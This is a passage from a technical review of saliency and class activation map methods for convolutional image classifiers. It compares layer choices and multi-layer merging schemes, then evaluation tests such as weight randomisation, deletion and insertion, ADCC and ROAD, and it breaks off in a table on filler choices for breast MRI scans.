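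On DiFull, the gradient-based methods were nearly perfect at all layers, because a disconnected photograph has zero gradients, and only the enlargement of the maps spread some values across the borders. On DiPart, their scores fell at layers closer to the input, as the receptive fields that crossed the borders grew. Grad-CAM, Grad-CAM++, Ablation-CAM and Score-CAM highlighted both photographs of the repeated class and did worse on DiFull than on GridPG at the final layer. LayerCAM avoided this error because it keeps the gradient at each cell.

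Two of the eleven methods measure how the network's output changes when parts of the input are hidden, without using the network's internals. One covers a small patch at a time and did well on DiFull at all layers. The other, RISE, uses random masks and did poorly throughout, because pixels outside the right photograph get credit for the effect of pixels inside it that fall under the same mask.

Rao and colleagues sorted each method's maps by localisation score and averaged them within bands, from the best 2% to the worst 2%, to avoid relying on a few chosen pictures. The worst maps on GridPG often highlighted another photograph with features that suited the chosen class, such as one of a second breed of dog. The network may have used those features, but GridPG can't show whether it did. None of the three settings can show whether a map is accurate within the correct photograph.

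The input-level maps scored poorly largely because fine-grained noise hid the correct location. Rao and colleagues blurred these maps so that positive and negative values from neighbouring pixels could cancel. With a blur 257 pixels wide on a 448-pixel grid, integrated gradients at the input of VGG11 outperformed Grad-CAM at the final layer. But a blur this wide removes fine detail, so the input-level map ends up no sharper than the deep one.

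Blurring improved the results of gradient times pixel value in VGG11, but not in ResNet18 or in a VGG11 with batch normalisation. Rao and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation centres its outputs around zero, which scrambles the signs of the products, while its biases hold the information about what counts for or against a class. The sign changes that Grabska-Barwińska found in ResNet-50 are consistent with this explanation.

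### Edges and objects

The common summary that shallow maps show edges and deep maps show objects is roughly right as a description of filters, and it fits the names that Bau and colleagues' procedure gave the filters. Cheng and colleagues traced a decision backwards, from the class "person" to filters for faces and hands, then to eyes, noses and lower jaws, and finally to edges and blobs.

A heatmap, however, combines the activations of many filters with their gradients, so it shows more than what the filters respond to, and the result depends on the method. In Grabska-Barwińska's VGG-16 example, the maps of gradient times activation were concentrated on the gazelle at most layers. The shallow filters responded to edges, but multiplying by the gradients singled out the edges that mattered for the class. Grad-CAM loses this selection when it averages the gradients, so its shallow maps come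 closer to showing every edge in the picture.

The maps' resolution also contributes to the impression that deeper layers respond to whole objects. A 7×7 map is too coarse to follow outlines the way a 56×56 map can, so a deep map would show a dog-sized blob even if the network relied only on the texture of the dog's coat.

### When a shallow map is the same for every class

Identical shallow maps for two classes are weak evidence that the network treated the classes alike at that layer. The equation for the layer totals applies to both, so the difference between their scores is

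$$y^c - y^d = \sum_k \sum_{i,j} \left(G^{k,c}_{ij} - G^{k,d}_{ij}\right) A^k_{ij} + \text{difference in later bias terms}$$

If the scores differ, either the sums of gradient times activation differ or the bias terms do. Averaging, the ReLU and rescaling can hide a difference in the sums in the finished map, and the map doesn't include the bias terms.

The two classes may also share evidence, as "fox" and "dog" shared the fur filter in the earlier example. In that case, identical maps don't show why the network preferred one class. The map of gradient times activation for $y^c - y^d$, with both positive and negative values kept, shows this better, though it also leaves out the biases of later layers.

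A filter in an intermediate layer can provide evidence for a particular class even when it responds to something as small as an ear. Cheng and colleagues examined a photograph of a dog that VGG-16 had labelled "cat" with a probability of 99%. The most important filter in the last stage supplied 32.3% of the evidence. The filter that supported it most in the previous stage responded to the dog's ear, and the image patches that activated this earlier filter most showed cats' ears. When the researchers covered the dog's ear, the network labelled the photograph "dog" with a probability of 65%.

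## Choosing and combining several layers

The map from ResNet-50's last layer separates classes well but has only 49 cells, while maps from earlier layers have more cells and more noise. Several methods merge maps from different depths to get both class detail and spatial detail. Each layer's map already describes the same class score, so a merged map no longer divides that score into parts. It only shows where the evidence probably lies, and its quality depends on the layers, the weights, the merging rule and the size of the object.

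### One layer per resolution level

Neighbouring layers often produce maps of the same size. The last three blocks of ResNet-50 all produce 7×7 maps, and the last three convolutions of VGG-16 all produce 14×14 maps. Averaging such maps can even out their differences but does not increase the resolution. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues therefore select layers by grid size instead of depth. They take at most one layer per resolution, always the deepest, because it carries the most information about the class. They leave out the layers in EfficientNet that reduce each feature map to a single cell, because enlarging such a map gives the same value everywhere.

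Sattarzadeh, Sudhakar and colleagues (2020), in *Explaining Convolutional Neural Networks through Attribution-Based Input Sampling and Block-Wise Feature Aggregation*, chose the same layers for another reason. They describe a network as a chain of blocks joined by pooling steps. Shortcuts let a signal bypass any single layer inside a block, but every signal must pass through the steps between blocks. They cite an earlier experiment in which removing one layer at a time from a residual network reduced accuracy substantially only at those steps. They conclude that the last layer of each block holds most of the information.

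That experiment shows that the network depends on the steps between blocks, but not that the layers just before them give the best maps. The equation for layer totals better justifies using only those layers. In a ReLU network, any layer that every signal passes through accounts for the whole score, apart from later biases, so leaving out its neighbours loses no evidence.

Sattarzadeh and colleagues use "block" for a whole resolution level, meaning everything between two reductions of the grid. In ResNet-50 the word usually means a much smaller unit, and the four levels contain 3, 4, 6 and 3 of these units. A plain average over all 16 would count the 14×14 level six times and the 7×7 level three times, only because of how the network was built.

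The rule does not determine how many levels to include. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues tried several combinations on training images. The best combination paired the deepest level with one from the middle of the network, for both brain scans (8×8 and 30×30) and photographs (7×7 and 28×28).

### Adding and multiplying when one layer is noisy

For example, an image might be a row of four pixels with an object at pixel 3. The deep layer has two cells, each covering two pixels, and it highlights pixels 3 and 4. The shallow layer has four cells, one per pixel, and it responds to the object but also to a background edge at pixel 1. In a second version of the example, the shallow layer responds only to the edge.

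| Map | Pixel 1 (edge) | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 (object) | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shallow, with stray edge** | 0.9 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Average with deep | 0.5 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.6 |
| Product with deep | 0.09 | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| **Shallow, also missing the object** | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Average with deep | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Product with deep | 0.09 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |

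Averaging the maps gives the stray edge half the value of the object. Multiplying them almost removes the edge and separates the object more clearly from pixel 4. But a product is high only where every layer's map is high, so a single map that misses the object removes it from the result. Rescaling the last row to a maximum of 1 gives 0.45, 0, 0, 1, which makes the stray edge look like moderately strong evidence.

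### LayerCAM and SISE

LayerCAM weights every cell separately, which makes its maps usable at several depths. Jiang and colleagues merge these maps, from coarse to fine, into one. In *Poly-CAM*, Englebert, Cornu and De Vleeschouwer (2022) tested the merged map on 2,000 ImageNet photographs, using one layer per level and the recommended scaling for the first two. Their insertion score averages the class probability while adding pixels to a blurred image, most important first, so higher is better. Their deletion score does the same while blurring pixels in that order, so lower is better.

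On VGG-16, insertion minus deletion was 0.44 for merged LayerCAM and 0.40 for Grad-CAM. Insertion was 0.58 for both, so the whole gain came from deletion. On ResNet-50, the two methods tied at 0.35. Englebert and colleagues also found the merged maps noisier than ordinary class activation maps, which they attribute to the gradients.

SISE, the method of Sattarzadeh and colleagues, uses gradients only to select filters:

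1. At each level, keep the feature maps whose gradients have a positive sum. In ResNet-50, about 1,900 of 3,904 remain.
2. Enlarge each map, rescale it to values between 0 and 1, and mask the image with it, as Score-CAM does. Record the network's confidence in the class.
3. Divide each mask by its total, so that large masks have no advantage, and average the masks weighted by the recorded confidences. This gives one map per level.
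4. Add the shallowest map to the next deeper one, and set the sum to zero wherever the deeper map is below a threshold. Repeat this with each deeper level.

Otsu's method sets the threshold at the value that best divides a map into a high and a low group. In the example, step 4 removes pixels 1 and 2 and gives 0, 0, 2, 1.2. In the second version it gives 0, 0, 1, 1.2, so the stray edge disappears and the object remains. Only a low value in the deep map removes a pixel, so SISE cannot recover an object that the deep map misses.

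On PASCAL VOC 2007 with ResNet-50, 66.1% of SISE's map fell inside the annotated objects, compared with 60.1% for Grad-CAM. When the network received only the top 15% of pixels, its confidence fell by 30.9% with SISE and 35.8% with Grad-CAM. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of merging layers, because SISE also replaces Grad-CAM's filter weights with masking. SISE took 9.21 seconds per image, compared with 0.019 seconds for Grad-CAM.

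### Poly-CAM: refining the deep map level by level

Poly-CAM multiplies, but it adjusts the shallow map first. It starts with the map of the deepest level and moves towards the image:

$$P_l = N_l \odot \text{up}(P_{l+1})$$

Here $\text{up}$ enlarges the result so far to the grid of level $l$. $N_l$ is that level's class activation map, with each value divided by the mean of the group of cells that lie under the same cell of the next deeper level. The shallow layer therefore determines how a deep cell's value is distributed, but has little influence on the total.

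If the example uses copying instead of interpolation, dividing the shallow values 1 and 0.2 by their mean of 0.6 gives 1.67 and 0.33. Multiplying by the deep map then gives 0.2, 0, 1.67, 0.33. The right half still adds up to 2, as in the deep map. If the shallow layer does not respond to the object, the result is 0.2, 0, 0, 2, and the object's share moves to the pixel beside it.

Englebert and colleagues found that without this division, the maps highlighted only a few high-contrast details, such as eyes and beaks, and missed other relevant parts.

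Poly-CAM computes its filter weights by masking the image. The variant in the following table measures both how much the class probability rises when only a filter's region is visible and how much it falls when that region is hidden. For ResNet-50, this requires about 7,800 masked images per explanation. The table's scores are insertion minus deletion.

| Level | VGG-16, alone | VGG-16, with all deeper levels | ResNet-50, alone | ResNet-50, with all deeper levels |
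|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deepest | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Fourth | 0.39 | 0.45 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| Third | 0.34 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Second | 0.29 | 0.45 | 0.27 | 0.39 |
| First | 0.26 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.39 |

Combining levels clearly helped on VGG-16, although nearly all of the gain came from adding the fourth level. On ResNet-50, the fourth level alone scored as well as all five together, so by this measure choosing a better single layer would have been enough.

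### RefineCAM: multiplying the maps directly

Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026), in *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, introduced RefineCAM, which multiplies the enlarged maps without Poly-CAM's adjustment:

$$R_l = \prod_{m \geq l} L_m$$

$L_m$ is the map of level $m$, and any class activation method can produce it. RefineCAM multiplies the maps of the chosen level and all deeper ones, then rescales the product. A pixel at half strength in each of four maps has a product of 1/16, so only pixels that are strong in every map remain visible. Domeniconi and colleagues note that the method can't recover regions that the original maps omit.

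RefineCAM was tested at the shallowest level of four networks, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. The score, ARCC, is higher for maps that rank pixels well, cover little of the image and change little when recomputed on the masked image. Each entry gives the score before and after refinement.

| Method | VGG11 | ResNet18 | ConvNeXt-Tiny | Swin-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.22 → 0.27 | 0.37 → 0.51 | 0.47 → 0.65 | 0.15 → 0.07 |
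| LayerCAM | 0.28 → 0.29 | 0.52 → 0.55 | 0.58 → 0.64 | 0.30 → 0.27 |
| Score-CAM | 0.24 → 0.29 | 0.37 → 0.54 | 0.34 → 0.35 | 0.41 → 0.50 |
| ShapleyCAM | 0.44 → 0.49 | 0.42 → 0.57 | 0.42 → 0.48 | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.42 → 0.37 | 0.51 → 0.44 | 0.39 → 0.36 | 0.28 → 0.19 |

The score rose in 13 of the 20 cases. It fell for Guided Grad-CAM on every network, probably because its thin lines rarely coincide at different levels. It also fell for three other methods on Swin-Tiny, a transformer rather than a convolutional network.

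The starting point was weak, since most of these methods work badly at the shallowest level. The comparison doesn't include the usual last-layer map, so it shows that deep maps can clean up a shallow one, but not that the result is better than the deep map alone.

Part of the gain may also come from compactness. Domeniconi and colleagues compared the product of $N$ maps with their geometric mean, which is the $N$-th root of that product. Both rank the pixels identically because taking a root doesn't change their order. Yet the product scored higher on ARCC for four of the five methods, for example 0.63 against 0.57 for Grad-CAM++. The difference must come from the parts of ARCC that depend on the values themselves, and multiplication shrinks all but the highest values. Domeniconi and colleagues did not test addition.

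### Winsor-CAM: every layer, with a limit on each weight

Wall, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Winsor-CAM*, use all the convolutional layers. They compute a Grad-CAM map at each layer and give the layer a score $s_i$, the mean of its filter weights, with negative means set to zero. Layers with a score of zero drop out. The method then cuts off the remaining scores at a percentile $p$, a step known in statistics as Winsorising, and turns them into layer weights:

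$$\lambda_i = 0.1 + 0.9\,\frac{\min(s_i, T) - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

$T$ is the $p$-th percentile. The final map is the sum of the enlarged Grad-CAM maps, each multiplied by its $\lambda_i$. With scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10, the weights are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1 at $p = 100$, where nothing is cut off. At $p = 50$ they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.25 and 0.25, and at $p = 0$ all four are 0.1. The user can change $p$ to shift emphasis between deep and shallow layers.

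The layer score is a questionable measure of importance. Filter weights of 5 and −5 average to zero, so a layer could be excluded even though both filters strongly affect the class. The score also does not account for how strongly the filters responded.

Wall and colleagues tested Winsor-CAM most thoroughly on DenseNet-121, using correctly classified photographs from PASCAL VOC 2012. Their main results use the best of 11 values of $p$ for each image and each measure. For IoU, choosing $p$ this way requires the annotated outline, which a user would not normally have.

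| Map | IoU (%) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, last convolution | 39.0 | 0.623 | 0.242 |
| FullGrad | 43.3 | 0.588 | 0.251 |
| Plain average of all layers | 42.8 | 0.648 | 0.207 |
| Winsor-CAM, one $p$ for all images | 44.1–44.5 | 0.636–0.643 | 0.208–0.215 |
| Winsor-CAM, best $p$ each time | 46.8 | 0.656 | 0.197 |

Winsor-CAM with any fixed $p$ beat FullGrad on all three measures, but its insertion and deletion scores were slightly worse than the plain average's. The limit on the weights seems to matter little for IoU. At $p = 0$, where all remaining layers have equal weights, the IoU was already 44.2%. Most of the improvement in IoU over the plain average therefore appears to come from dropping layers with a score of zero.

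Another test by Wall and colleagues seems to contradict the rule of one layer per level. Averaging only the layers of DenseNet's last block, all with 7×7 grids, raised the IoU from 39.0% to 42.5%, and including the other layers added just 0.3 points. This is likely because DenseNet's last convolution supplies only a small fraction of the feature maps that the classifier uses, so adding its neighbours brings in missing filters rather than finer detail. In the other five networks, plain averaging over all layers gave a lower IoU than the last layer alone (28.0% versus 39.8% for EfficientNet-B0).

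For EfficientNet-B0, the last layer alone gave a higher IoU than Winsor-CAM on the photographs. On images of intestinal polyps, the last layer alone reached 34.2%, compared with 24.1% for Winsor-CAM with the best $p$.

### How many cells an object needs

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues propose a way to decide in advance whether a finer level is worth adding. An object that fills a fraction $\rho$ of the image covers about

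$$n = \rho \times H \times W$$

cells of a grid with $H$ rows and $W$ columns.

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues set the minimum object size at about four cells, two in each direction ($2 \times 2 = 4$). Their reason is that an enlarged map peaks at the centre of a cell, so the pointing game can succeed only if the object contains a centre. The centres are one cell apart, and an object narrower than one cell can fit between them.

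Requiring two cells in each direction is stricter than necessary for this argument, because any stretch one cell long already contains a cell's centre. Two cells in each direction give the stronger guarantee that at least one whole cell lies inside a roughly square object. The four-cell minimum is therefore a rule of thumb, and they also present it as a geometric argument, not a theorem. By this rule, a 7×7 grid is fine enough for objects that fill at least 8.2% of the image, and a 14×14 grid for those that fill at least 2.0%.

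A pituitary tumour fills 1.41% of the brain scan on average. It therefore covers $0.0141 \times 8 \times 8 = 0.90$ cells of the deepest grid, which is 8 × 8, and $0.0141 \times 30 \times 30 = 12.7$ cells of the finer 30 × 30 grid. The table compares the three tumour types, using low-rank location weights for all of them.

| Tumour | Share of image (%) | Cells, 8×8 | Cells, 30×30 | Pointing game, 8×8 only (%) | Pointing game, both grids (%) |
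|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glioma | 3.86 | 2.47 | 34.7 | 14.6 | 23.6 |
| Meningioma | 4.66 | 2.98 | 41.9 | 53.4 | 75.1 |
| Pituitary | 1.41 | 0.90 | 12.7 | 7.3 | 27.7 |

Accuracy for pituitary tumours almost quadrupled, which fits the rule, but accuracy for meningiomas rose slightly more in percentage points. Gliomas cover nearly as many cells as meningiomas, but their accuracy rose less than half as much. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues suggest that the classifier may recognise gliomas partly by swelling around the tumour, outside the annotated area.

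The coarse grid alone doesn't easily explain the 7.3% either. A compact object that covers 0.90 cells would, if placed at random, contain a cell centre nearly 90% of the time. But the pituitary gland lies on the midline of the head, which in a scan from the front or from above falls between two columns of cell centres on an 8×8 grid. Pituitary tumours may therefore miss the cell centres unusually often, but the network may also favour other cells.

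The rule is based on the size of the annotated object. If a network relies on only a small part of the object, the number of cells covered by that part matters instead.

### When a second level helps and when it hurts

Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues merge two levels by rescaling each map to values between 0 and 1, enlarging it and taking a weighted average of the two. They weight the levels equally for brain scans and give the deeper one twice the weight for photographs. They applied this to both their location weights and SVD-Grad-CAM, a method that simplifies each filter's gradient map and averages it into one weight for that filter.

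| Weights | Levels | MRI: pointing game (%) | MRI: lift | MRI: IoU (%) | Photographs: pointing game (%) | Photographs: lift | Photographs: IoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | One | 20.49 | 1.63 | 11.71 | 90.01 | 1.54 | 37.45 |
| Filter | Two | 18.74 | 1.47 | 10.04 | 90.51 | 1.46 | 35.05 |
| Location | One | 25.84 | 2.19 | 14.92 | 91.15 | 1.72 | 29.01 |
| Location | Two | 43.31 | 2.31 | 15.42 | 94.72 | 1.71 | 26.10 |

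On the brain scans, adding the second level lowered pointing-game accuracy by 1.8 points with filter weights and raised it by 17.5 points with location weights. Filter weights also did badly on single shallow layers, so with them the finer map mostly adds noise. The poor performance of plain averaging in the Winsor-CAM tests, which also used filter weights, is consistent with this. The brain-scan comparison slightly favours location weights, because Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues chose the levels and their shares for that method.

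On the brain scans, the two-level map scored 43.3% and HiResCAM 25.4%, but HiResCAM used only the deepest level. With one level each, the two methods scored almost the same. Merging two HiResCAM maps might therefore give much of the same improvement, but the main comparison omits this control.

The benefit depends strongly on object size. On the photographs, the second level raised pointing-game accuracy by 21.4 points for objects filling less than 5% of the image, but by only 1.0 point for those filling more than 35%. From this trend, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues estimated a gain of 17.4 points for tumours of average size, close to the measured 17.5, though they caution against drawing strong conclusions from the match.

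The second level improved the other localisation measures only for small objects. Over all photographs, it lowered both the IoU and the share of the map inside the annotated box. For objects that fill less than 10% of the image, it raised the IoU by 1.5 points and slightly increased the share inside the box. As larger objects were gradually included, the effect on both measures went from positive to negative at an average object size between 3.3 and 4.5 cells. This agrees with the four-cell rule, but each average also includes much smaller objects, so it does not give the exact break-even size for a single object.

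Better localisation also did not always improve results when pixels were removed. In a test on 180 brain scans, the second level worsened the deletion score from 0.453 to 0.510 and left insertion almost unchanged, at 0.845 and 0.847. Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues argue that a finer map removes scattered pixels, which damages the image less than removing one solid patch, and that altered scans are unlike anything the network saw in training. The second objection also applies to insertion, where their method had the highest score. On photographs, the second level slightly improved both measures, but single-level HiResCAM still did better on both.

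## Testing whether a map reflects what the network used

Nobody knows exactly which pixels a trained network used, so researchers test maps indirectly. They scramble the network's weights and check whether the map changes, or remove the highlighted pixels and check whether the class score falls. In a few cases, they build images for which they know roughly what a correct map looks like. Each of these tests catches only some bad maps.

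### Randomising the weights

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) starts from the requirement that a map should change when the network does. An edge detector fails this requirement because it traces the outlines in any photograph without using a network, yet its output can look like a good explanation.

The main test replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the last to the first, and recomputes the map after each step. Rank correlation is the usual way to compare each new map with the original. It is 1 if both maps put the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. A second test trains the network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. If the map is the same as for a network trained on the correct labels, it can't reflect any relationship between pictures and classes.

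Grad-CAM and plain gradients passed both tests. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM failed, and in the first test their maps barely changed even when the whole network was randomized.

The test's result depends partly on how one compares the maps. With gradient times pixel value, the outline of a bird stayed visible after several blocks of layers were randomized. The rank correlation of the maps' absolute values also stayed high, but that of the signed values fell to zero almost immediately. On the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small patches of two images, Grad-CAM's maps for an Inception network stayed about as similar to the originals as the maps from the two methods that failed the test.

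### Randomising only the classifier head

In November 2026, Shahbodaghkhan and colleagues ran the weight test on 60 brain scans, with five sets of random weights. Randomising just the classifier head makes the network useless as a classifier. The table shows the absolute rank correlation with the original map, so lower values mean a larger change.

| Method | Head random | Head and layers back to a middle block random |
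|---|---|---|
| Eigen-CAM | 1.000 | 0.539 |
| LayerCAM | 0.920 | 0.553 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.683 | 0.355 |
| XGrad-CAM | 0.487 | 0.275 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.330 | 0.278 |
| Low-rank weights | 0.307 | 0.348 |
| HiResCAM | 0.265 | 0.276 |

Eigen-CAM's value is exactly 1 because the method uses only activations, which the network computes before the head. Its map therefore can't explain why the network chose one class over another.

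The lowest values in the table are probably close to what unrelated maps would give. Positive and negative correlations don't cancel when their absolute values are averaged, so even two unrelated sets of 64 numbers, the size of an 8×8 map, have an average absolute correlation of about 0.10. The average is higher if neighbouring cells resemble each other, as they do in real maps. Most of the differences in the last column are smaller than the variation between random draws.

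LayerCAM uses gradients, so its 0.920 needs a different explanation. The likely cause is its rule of keeping only positive location weights. A random head gives about half the filters a positive weight and half a negative one. If a method keeps the signs, whatever the filters have in common tends to cancel. LayerCAM discards the negative half, so nothing cancels. For random weights with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the average of $\text{ReLU}(w)$ is $\sigma/\sqrt{2\pi}$, or about $0.4\,\sigma$. If the gradient is the same at every cell of a feature map, LayerCAM's expected map is therefore proportional to

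$$0.4\,\sigma \sum_k A^k$$

which is the total activation at each cell and has nothing to do with the class. A trained head also has weights of both signs, so the original map contains much of the same pattern.

Suppose four filters have activations $(3, 1)$, $(4, 1)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(3, 0)$ at two cells. The trained head has weights 1, −2, 2 and −1, and a second head has the same weights with every sign reversed.

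| Map | Trained head | Signs reversed |
|---|---|---|
| HiResCAM, before the ReLU | (−4, 1) | (4, −1) |
| LayerCAM | (7, 3) | (11, 2) |

The evidence has reversed, but LayerCAM highlights the left cell both times because all the filters respond more strongly there. Grad-CAM++ also uses only positive weights, which is consistent with its high value of 0.683. The example also shows a weakness of the measure, which takes the absolute value of the correlation. HiResCAM's order is reversed, so its correlation is −1, but the measure would count this as no change.

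### Why random noise passes

A map of random numbers, drawn afresh each time, changes completely whenever the weights do. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that such a map gets an excellent score on SSIM. One factor of that index is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances of the two maps within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance and $C$ is a small constant. Unrelated maps have a covariance of zero, so the index is close to zero too. Pixel gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass.

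Even a faithful map should keep part of its shape when weights are randomised. If the early layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no head can use it, whether trained or random. Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Suppose one group of activations is at least ten times as strong as another group of the same size, and random weights give the strong group a positive total contribution to a unit in the next layer. By a theorem of Binder and colleagues, the weak group then has at most about a 3% chance of contributing as much. In a ResNet, shortcuts also carry the signal around a randomised layer. When a single layer of a ResNet-34 was randomised, the class scores stayed clearly correlated with the original ones.

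Binder and colleagues also compared the weight randomisation test with a removal test on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, in which they replaced the 30 highest-rated patches with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did clearly better on the removal test than plain gradients, gradient times pixel value and integrated gradients, although it had done worse than all three on the randomisation test. They conclude that the randomisation test can show whether a map depends on the weights at all, but can't rank the methods that pass.

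A saliency method can also fail a sanity check because of the images used. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that maps from a trained and a random network may both highlight a handwritten digit because the picture contains nothing else. They therefore paired photographs from two groups of classes and trained a ResNet-18 to name only the one from the first group. Guided backpropagation passed the check on this task. For an espresso next to a baboon, it marked both objects when the weights were random, but only the espresso after training.

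A method can pass this test and still highlight areas the network did not use. Grad-CAM passes, but in the blind-region experiment it highlighted the strip that the network could not use.

### Deletion and insertion

Pixel removal tests the map on the trained network itself. Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced deletion and insertion, the scores that several of the earlier comparisons used. Deletion removes pixels in order of importance, starting with the most important, and records the class probability $p(q)$ after a fraction $q$ of the pixels has gone. The score is the area under the curve:

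$$\text{Deletion} = \int_0^1 p(q)\,dq$$

Lower is better for deletion and higher for insertion, which starts from a blurred picture and restores the pixels in the same order.

In this example, the four quarters of a picture show a dog's head, its body, grass and sky. The network gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 if the head is visible and 0.1 if it isn't. The table shows deletion one quarter at a time, with straight lines between the points.

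| Order of removal | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head first | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Grass first, then head | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Grass first, and the filler confuses the network | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |

Insertion gives 0.8 for the first map and 0.6 for the second. Both scores correctly prefer the map that puts the head first.

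In the last row, the network never used the grass, but a grey square in its place looks so odd that the prediction collapses anyway. The wrong map then scores as well as the right one. Removing pixels always means replacing them with something else, and the network may never have seen such a picture in training. Petsiuk and colleagues note that a classifier may mistake an oval region inserted on a plain canvas for a balloon, so they begin insertion with a blurred picture. For deletion they use a constant colour, because a good classifier can often infer what is in small blurred patches from their surroundings.

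*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) prefers deletion to insertion because the first steps of deletion stay close to the real photograph, while insertion starts far from it. It also found that sharper maps improved deletion scores and more spread-out maps improved insertion scores, so both scores partly measure how spread out a map is.

### Average drop and the maps that fool it

Average drop multiplies the image by the map, so that only highlighted regions stay visible. If $y$ is the class probability for the full image and $o$ the probability for the masked one, the drop in percent is

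$$100 \cdot \frac{\max(0,\; y - o)}{y}$$

averaged over many images. Lower is better. The obvious way to get a low value is to highlight everything.

In *Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability*, Poppi, Cornia and colleagues (2021) tested Fake-CAM, a map that is 1 everywhere except one corner pixel. On ImageNet's 50,000 validation images, its average drop for VGG-16 was 0.15%, compared with 26.13% for Score-CAM and 66.42% for Grad-CAM.

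Cai also uses a reversed version, which hides the highlighted regions and counts a large drop as good. Fake-CAM should also score almost perfectly on this version, because hiding what it highlights leaves only one pixel of the photograph.

Poppi and colleagues proposed a combined score, ADCC, to close this loophole. It adds two further measures to the average drop $D$, with all three on a scale from 0 to 1. Complexity, $X$, is the mean value of the map, so it penalises large highlights. Coherency, $H$, is high if the method produces a similar map again for the masked image. ADCC is the harmonic mean

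$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{\dfrac{1}{H} + \dfrac{1}{1 - X} + \dfrac{1}{1 - D}}$$

ADCC is a harmonic mean, so it is close to zero if any one of its terms is. One of those terms is 1 − complexity. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is nearly zero.

Domeniconi and colleagues found another trivial map that gets around this. HalfCAM has the value 0.5 at every pixel except two. Its complexity is 0.5, and its coherency is 1 because it is the same for every picture. Masking with it only makes the photograph fainter. If this costs no confidence, then

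$$\text{ADCC} = \frac{3}{1 + 2 + 1} = 0.75$$

Poppi and colleagues measured a score of 0.753 for Grad-CAM on ResNet-50. Domeniconi and colleagues tested four networks on 1,000 ImageNet photographs and confirmed the weakness of two metrics, average drop and ADCC. HalfCAM, which is not a real attribution method, had scores comparable to those of real methods on both.

### ROAD: filling gaps from the neighbours

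Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that a fixed filler also leaves the outline of the removed region visible, and that the outline alone can reveal the class. They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, but showed it only which pixels an attribution method had ranked highest, not the pixels' colours. The network was right almost 80% of the time, compared with 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. This problem matters most in tests that retrain the network after the removal, because the new network can learn to use the outlines to identify the class.

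Their remedy, ROAD, replaces each missing pixel with a weighted mean of its neighbours:

$$x = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

If neighbouring pixels are missing too, the procedure solves all their equations together. It then adds a little noise so that the network can't detect filled pixels by their perfect regularity.

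Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods by removing the most important pixels first, then again by removing the least important first. With a fixed filler, the two rankings were almost unrelated (correlation 0.01). The new filler raised the correlation to 0.58. Retraining the network also no longer changed the rankings much, so they left it out, which cut the time for testing one method from more than an hour to 33 seconds.

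Domeniconi and colleagues turn the procedure into one number by comparing the two orders at several fractions $q$:

$$\text{ROAD} = \text{mean over } q \text{ of } \left(p_{\text{least}}(q) - p_{\text{most}}(q)\right)$$

Here $p_{\text{least}}$ is the class probability after removing the least important pixels, and $p_{\text{most}}$ is the probability after removing the most important ones. In the dog example, with 25%, 50% and 75% of the pixels removed, the map that ranks the head first scores 0.8, and a map with the order grass, head, body, sky scores 0.27. HalfCAM's map has almost no order, so its score should be about zero.

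ROAD, deletion and insertion depend only on the order of a map's values, not their size. Domeniconi and colleagues raised every value of a Grad-CAM++ map to the power 1/8, which makes faint regions much brighter without changing the order. ROAD stayed at 0.71, but ARCC, their score from the RefineCAM tests, which is ADCC with ROAD in place of $1 - D$, fell from 0.83 to 0.63.

ARCC also measures properties other than faithfulness. Its complexity term penalises a large highlighted area even if the network did use most of the picture, and a map that always marked the centre would get a perfect score for coherency.

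### Breast scans and the choice of filler

In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) measured how much the filler affects a deletion test. They used a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into three classes: no lesion, benign and malignant. A vision transformer cuts each picture into patches and combines information from them through learned attention weights, so attention masking can make it ignore a patch completely. They compared this masking with painting patches black, white or the darkest value in the scan. The black and white values lay outside the range of every test scan.

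| Deletion score (lower is better) | Black | White | Darkest value | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
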